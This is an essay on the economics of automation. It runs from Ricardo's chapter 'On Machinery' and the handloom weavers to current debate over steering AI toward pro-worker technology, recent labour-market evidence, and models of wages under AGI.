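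Ricardo's record in Parliament gives little support to the idea that the weavers changed his mind. Cannan found in *Ricardo in Parliament* (1894), a study of the speeches, that the poor-law committee took very little evidence, none of it general, so Ricardo did not have to learn much about the subject. His well-known statement that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour" came on 16 December 1819, four months after Peterloo. Acemoglu and Johnson also quote his first speech, in which he called inadequate wages one of two great evils. They leave out the other, "a redundant population", and he opposed the bill under debate because he thought it would encourage the poor to have more children.

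Ricardo certainly knew of the complaint against power looms by 29 June 1820, when an MP named Maxwell proposed an inquiry into relief for cotton weavers and suggested taxing the machines. Ricardo answered that the government should remove restrictions on trade, and that interference would do harm. His answer doesn't show what he then believed about machinery and jobs, because he still opposed discouraging machines after he had changed his mind. His view is clearer in a letter from the same year, in which he told McCulloch that the use of machinery "never diminishes the demand for labour".

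The rival explanation is that an argument changed Ricardo's mind. In 1817 John Barton published a pamphlet that, according to *Technology and Unemployment*, started the century's debate on machinery. Barton argued that more wealth does not always bring an equal increase in the demand for labour, because manufacturers and farmers sometimes put their savings into machines or permanent improvements. He wrote to Ricardo, who replied on 20 May 1817 that no new machinery "entirely supersedes the use of the labour of man". Because Ricardo rejected the argument then, Acemoglu and Johnson think events are more likely to have changed his mind later.

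But Ricardo met Barton's argument again. McCulloch reviewed Barton's pamphlet favourably in January 1820, and Malthus quoted it in a book that Ricardo studied closely that autumn, writing notes on it while he revised the *Principles*. In one note he wrote that if capital goes into machinery "there will be little demand for an increased quantity of labour". In another he asked what would happen to workers if horses did almost all their work, a case much like the one he used in the chapter. In the Liberty Fund introduction, Sraffa treats these notes as a transitional stage. Ricardo apparently had not changed his view by 29 November 1820, but on 12 March 1821 Malthus mentioned in a letter that Ricardo had. The published chapter cites Barton with approval.

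Sraffa also quotes the diary of an acquaintance named Mallet, who raised an objection about machinery at Ricardo's dinner table in about 1820. Mallet wrote that Ricardo disagreed at the time, but later told him that the objection had led him to reconsider the subject and write the chapter. This is the closest we have to Ricardo's own explanation, although Mallet wrote it down about three years after the dinner and had an obvious interest in a story that gave him credit for the change.

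The documents are stronger evidence that Barton and Mallet changed Ricardo's mind than that the weavers did. The chapter also fits their influence better, because the workers in its main example lose their jobs outright. Most handloom weavers kept working for less and less money, which is closer to Wicksell's example than to Ricardo's. The unrest may have made Ricardo more willing to listen, but none of the letters and notes that Sraffa cites gives the weavers as a reason.

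In 1820 Ricardo talked McCulloch out of Barton's view, and McCulloch then wrote an article for the *Edinburgh Review* maintaining that no improvement in machinery can reduce the demand for labour. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) identifies this article as the first appearance of his theory that the market compensates workers for the jobs that machines take. By the time the article came out, Ricardo had changed his own mind. Sraffa's notes to *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo, Vol. 8* show that Ricardo had told Malthus but not McCulloch, who first heard of it in a letter of 25 April 1821. In the same letter Ricardo assured him that the new edition contained little novelty.

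McCulloch's protest led to the sentence that Acemoglu and Johnson quote most. "If machinery could do all the work that labour now does", Ricardo replied on 30 June 1821, there would be no demand for labour. In both the book and the article they correctly attribute the line to a private letter, but their newspaper essay, *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, places it in the chapter "On Machinery". The mistake makes Ricardo look closer to the task model than he was. In the letter he imagines machines taking over every task, whereas the chapter's main example depends on what happens to capital. The essay also attributes a favourable view of machinery to the *Principles* of 1817, which contained no such view.

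### What Thompson adds

Ricardo wrote about employment and wages and paid little attention to who controlled the work. On control, Acemoglu and Johnson draw on the historian E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class*, written in the early 1960s. Thompson described handloom weaving as a family trade in which people chose when to work and could talk or sing at the loom. Weavers sold cloth, and in good times they were more like small businesspeople than employees. In a factory the owner set the hours and enforced discipline, and power looms let him replace skilled men with women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. One weaver told a parliamentary committee in 1835 that if employers wanted machines to replace manual labour, "they must find iron boys to mind them".

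A weaver who moved to a factory in 1820 might have earned more than at home, where average pay was by then a fifth lower, but he would have lost most of his independence, which average wages do not measure. Thompson thought that weavers resisted the factories until poverty left them no choice. But dislike of factory life cannot have been the main thing keeping them out at first, because in 1820 the factories had only 11,000 weaving jobs and there were 240,000 handloom weavers.

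Acemoglu and Johnson also take from Thompson an argument about power. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law prevented workers from bargaining together. Factory owners had an understanding not to hire people who had left another local employer, and the government did nothing to stop them. When workers are this weak, employers can keep most of the gains from a new technology, even one that raises the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore give two reasons why prosperity spread more widely after about 1850. Railways, heavy industry and American production methods created new tasks, and trade unions and a wider vote helped workers claim a share of the gains.

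Weakness of this kind makes a low wage more likely, but it doesn't explain why the weavers' pay collapsed when it did. They had no more say in Parliament in the 1790s, when they were doing well. The vote doesn't explain when wages recovered either, because real wages were rising by the late 1830s and working men in the towns did not get the vote in large numbers until 1867. The demand for labour seems to have improved before then. Even the Factory Act of 1833, which restricted child labour and provided for inspections, came from a Parliament that few workers had helped to elect.

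## Does the argument justify steering AI toward augmenting workers?

The task model shows that automation can hurt workers, but not that there is too much of it. A machine that lowers some people's pay may still add more to output than they lose, and a government could then allow the machine and compensate them. The case for steering AI therefore also requires that firms and inventors have a real choice between technologies, and that markets push them towards automation even where it wastes resources. Acemoglu and Johnson call this danger "excessive automation".

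### Why markets might automate too much

To show that there is a choice, *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes three hypothetical AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first guides untrained people through each repair, so airlines no longer have to pay for a mechanic's skill. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults. The third teaches them to maintain spacecraft, a new line of work with few experts. All three could use similar technology, but the first would cut mechanics' pay and the third would probably raise it.

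The claim about waste depends on a gap between what labour costs an employer and what it costs society. Suppose an employer pays $100 to have a job done by hand, of which $80 goes to the worker and $20 to the government in tax. The worker's best alternative is to look after family at home, which is worth $70 to the worker. A machine that does the job for $90 saves the employer $10. But the worker loses $10 and the government loses $20, so the country as a whole is $20 worse off.

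Without the tax, the employer would pay $80 for labour and would not buy the machine. But a machine costing $75 would still replace the worker, and the country would still lose $5, because the wage is higher than the worker's time is worth elsewhere. Economists call this extra pay a rent.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think both gaps exist in the United States. They cite a 2020 study by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo to argue that the tax code burdens firms that hire people much more heavily than firms that invest in algorithms to replace them. They also cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks in which workers earn rents. Such automation can raise profits even when it lowers total productivity.

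Inventors make what firms will buy, so a bias among buyers also biases research. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson add that leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and that start-ups design products to sell to those companies. They also blame the field's long-standing ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as machines that exceed all human capabilities.

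This part of the case has the least evidence. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge that nobody has authoritative estimates of how much AI work goes into automation, and rely on anecdotes and their own informal assessment. They also accept that if tools for workers are profitable but just slow to appear, the market should eventually supply them.

### The proposed remedies

In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that a tax on automation is impractical for now, because officials cannot easily tell automation from other uses of digital technology (quoted in Noah Smith's *Book review* on Noahpinion). They prefer to subsidise technologies that raise the labour share. They also want to strengthen unions, train workers, break up large technology companies, and reform taxes to favour investment in workers. In their newspaper essay, they call for limits on data collection and on surveillance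 at work.

The 2026 paper has nine proposals, which rest on different parts of the argument.

| Proposal | How it would work | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Equal taxes on labour and capital | Removes a reason to replace people with costlier machines | The task model, plus the tax gap |
| Health care and education | Public programmes buy tools that support staff | The model, if officials can recognise new tasks |
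| Research grants | Pay for research on how people and AI can work together | The model, if funders can recognise new tasks |
| Competitive prizes | Let rival designs compete for public money | The model, if judges can recognise new tasks |
| AI experts in government | Help agencies set goals and buy well | The need to carry out the other proposals |
| Antitrust enforcement | Makes room for firms with other business models | The power of large technology companies |
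| Worker voice | Gives unions and others a say in how AI is used | Workers' lack of power |
| Protection of expertise | Gives people more control over work used to train AI | Workers' lack of power |
| Looser licensing | Lets nurses, for example, do more of what doctors do | The gains from spreading expertise |

The economist Joshua Gans objects that none of these proposals has an obvious link to a bias in the market. This is a reasonable criticism of several of them, which might be good policy whether or not firms automate too much, but it is unfair to the tax proposal, which would directly remove the $20 gap in the example.

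The argument about power is also in tension with the argument about rents. A union that wins higher pay widens the gap between the wage and the worker's next best option, which gives the employer more reason to automate. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson say that managers on bad terms with a union may also automate to weaken it. Bargaining over pay could therefore speed up automation unless workers also have a say over technology.

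Daniel Sarewitz, in his review of the book, "Economists Being Economists" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2024), thinks that the real subject is power and that talk of "choice" adds nothing. He points out that in the book's own history, firms adopted worker-friendly technology when labour was scarce and workers were politically strong, which left the firms little choice. He dismisses the book's remedies, including worker training and tax reform, as unrelated to technological choice. He is right about training, which helps people cope with whatever technology firms adopt. But a tax that makes people more expensive than machines affects whether a firm chooses people or machines.

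### Why "augmentation" is the wrong target

In their newspaper essay, Acemoglu and Johnson contrast automation with augmentation, which they define as "making people more productive". This definition is a poor guide to steering AI. Acemoglu's own work with Fredric Kong and Restrepo shows that a technology that makes people better at their existing tasks can lower their wages if customers buy little more when the price falls (inelastic demand).

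Suppose a new tool lets every electrician install 10 per cent more cable a day, and the number of electricians stays the same. To sell the extra work, they have to cut their price. Their pay depends on both changes:

pay per worker = price × output per worker

If a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by about 2 per cent, the price has to fall by about 5 per cent, and pay rises by 5 per cent. If the same cut raises sales by only half a per cent, the price has to fall by 17 per cent, and pay drops by 9 per cent. Some electricians would then leave the trade, which would limit the fall in pay but reduce the number of jobs.

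New tasks, by contrast, raise both wages and the labour share in the model. Fibre-optic networks, for example, gave electricians a new kind of cabling to plan and maintain. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo therefore object to calling every technology that people work with "augmenting".

The 2026 paper replaces the simple contrast with five types of technology. A technology can make workers better at existing tasks, make machines better at existing tasks, automate tasks, create new tasks, or spread expertise to people who lacked it. Only technologies that create new tasks count as "unambiguously pro-worker". New tasks can matter a great deal over time, since more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But a new task pays well only if few people can do it. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery,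 but they paid little because the skills were common or easy to learn.

Spreading expertise helps newcomers at the expense of people already in the job. As ride-hailing made it easier to become a driver, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018. Their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the national average.

Gans sees a contradiction in the 2026 paper's definition of pro-worker technology as technology that makes expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so spreading it can make it less valuable. He adds that education also spreads expertise, and that nobody thinks education is bad for workers. New tasks can resolve the contradiction because they raise the demand for expertise as well as the supply. But Gans's point about education holds, and it suggests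 that "unambiguously pro-worker" is too strict a test for deciding what a government should support.

### Can governments choose better?

Smith doubts that firms have a "menu" of technologies to choose from. He found no example in the book of a government or union pushing a company towards a different technology for the sake of its workers. Officials would have to know the effects of inventions in advance to subsidise those that raise the labour share, and experts have a poor record of predicting such effects. Some predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists, but demand for them boomed. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) makes the same objection.

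Some of the examples in the 2026 paper support the critics. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson describe an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work and checks the results, and they consider it potentially pro-worker. They do not consider Amazon's app for managing delivery drivers pro-worker, although they guess that the technology is much the same. They write that the difference is intention. They cannot say which design will prevail or whether employers will turn the cleaners' assistant into a tool of control. A government that paid for the assistant therefore could not be sure that it would help workers.

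Their best reply is that the government already chooses technologies in health care and education. Public insurance pays 43 per cent of American health spending, and public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools. After a 2009 law offered hospitals incentives and penalties, the share of hospitals with electronic records rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. This is good evidence that governments can change which technologies people use, but it doesn't show that they can pick the ones that create work.

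Smith also lists studies in which companies that bought robots went on to employ more people. Most of these studies compare firms, and a firm that automates may grow by taking business from rivals that then cut jobs. They are therefore weak evidence about total employment, though one study on his list found job gains across local labour markets.

Smith would rather raise workers' incomes after the fact, through stronger bargaining institutions or wage subsidies paid for by taxes on capital income. Nobody would have to predict anything, and firms would still have a reason to find technologies that make workers worth hiring. But this approach overlaps with steering. In the earlier example, a $20 wage subsidy would keep the worker in the job just as well as abolishing the $20 tax. The remaining disagreement is over whether governments should also favour particular technologies, and Smith has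 the stronger argument wherever the state is not already the main buyer.

Cash payments to people who have lost their jobs replace income without creating work. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues that full employment should come first. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. His plan requires judging which services people need, which is easier than forecasting what an invention will do.

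Smith also worries that reviewing new technologies for their effect on jobs would delay American companies but not their Chinese rivals. Ricardo similarly argued against discouraging machinery because he expected that capital would then move abroad. This objection is strong against bans, long reviews and high taxes on automation in one country. It is weaker against cutting taxes on labour, or against buying better tools for hospitals and schools, which cannot easily move abroad. Ricardo's warning would apply if a government instead equalised taxes on labour and capital by raising those on capital.

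### What AI is doing to jobs

The broadest recent estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. As Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs*, the study found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 2005–19 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the study, the decline is due more to reduced hiring than to layoffs.

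The estimate depends on the trend continuing. Even in April 2023 there were only about 32.6 million white-collar jobs, so more than half of the gap is projected growth that never happened. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) adds that the cuts began long before AI threatened jobs on a large scale. The early fall in handloom weavers' pay raises the same timing problem. Output in the white-collar industries kept growing as they shed workers. Automation would cause this, but firms that had hired too many people could also cut staff without losing output.

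Entry-level job postings point more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings that were entry-level was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the broader economy hardly changed.

Other studies find the clearest effects among young people. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares college graduates by subject. For those whose subjects were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13 per cent, but it also reports effects of less than 1 per cent in Denmark.

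Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, found a different pattern in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They used records of what people do with the AI model Claude to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 per cent lower in the occupations that used AI most, but employment showed no detectable change. The effect on wages was largest for the lowest-paid workers and not significant for top earners. Slower wage growth without job losses could mean that AI has made skills less scarce, or that employers have kept the gains. It could also have other causes, since pay in low-wage service jobs had grown unusually fast just after the pandemic.

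Together, these studies make it likely that AI has already reduced demand for some junior workers in the United States. They cannot show how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs are due to AI, because most compare more exposed groups with less exposed ones and miss gains that both share. Jobs that emerge from new technologies are also hard to capture in standard statistics, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs*. None of the studies tests whether automation is excessive, which would require comparing what firms save with what society loses.

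### If AI can also do the new tasks

New tasks help workers only while people are better at them than machines. In 2018 Acemoglu and Restrepo thought complex reasoning and abstract problem-solving could not be automated. By late 2026 AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, so abstract reasoning no longer marks the limit of what machines can do.

In February 2026 Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson emphasised a different limit, which was reliability. They argued that a tool that replaces a doctor has to be right almost every time, whereas one that advises a doctor can be useful despite its mistakes, as a stethoscope is. AI's success in mathematics doesn't settle whether it can be reliable enough to replace professionals, because a computer can check a proof but not most medical or legal judgements. Still, their view that AGI is distant looks weaker than it did in February. They also argued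 that it would be foolish to treat AGI as certain and that societies should prepare for several futures. That approach suits tax reform, which would do little harm if AGI came early, but it is less reassuring for someone deciding whether to spend years learning a new trade.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo models the extreme case of AGI, which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with compute (computing power). He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work because compute is more valuable elsewhere. For this reason, Restrepo thinks that much of today's work "may never be automated" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

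Wages would then approach the value of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work. Output would depend on compute and labour simply added together, which gives a rough formula for the labour share:

labour share = hL / (Q + hL)

Here L is the number of workers, h the compute needed to replace one of them, and Q the total stock of compute. If hL and Q are both 100, workers receive half of all income. If Q grows to 9,900, they receive 1 per cent. Pay per worker need not have fallen, since output has grown fifty-fold while the number of workers has stayed the same. But almost all of the growth has gone to the owners of compute.

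In that world, creating new tasks would no longer have the effect it has in the task model. Employers would pay a person no more for a new task than it would cost to have compute do it. Steering could still affect how quickly the economy reached that state, and whether the remaining jobs were pleasant or closely watched. But to share in the growth, people would need to own some of the compute or receive part of its income through taxes. Bargaining power at work would be a poor substitute, because a strike by people doing supplementary work would not stop growth.
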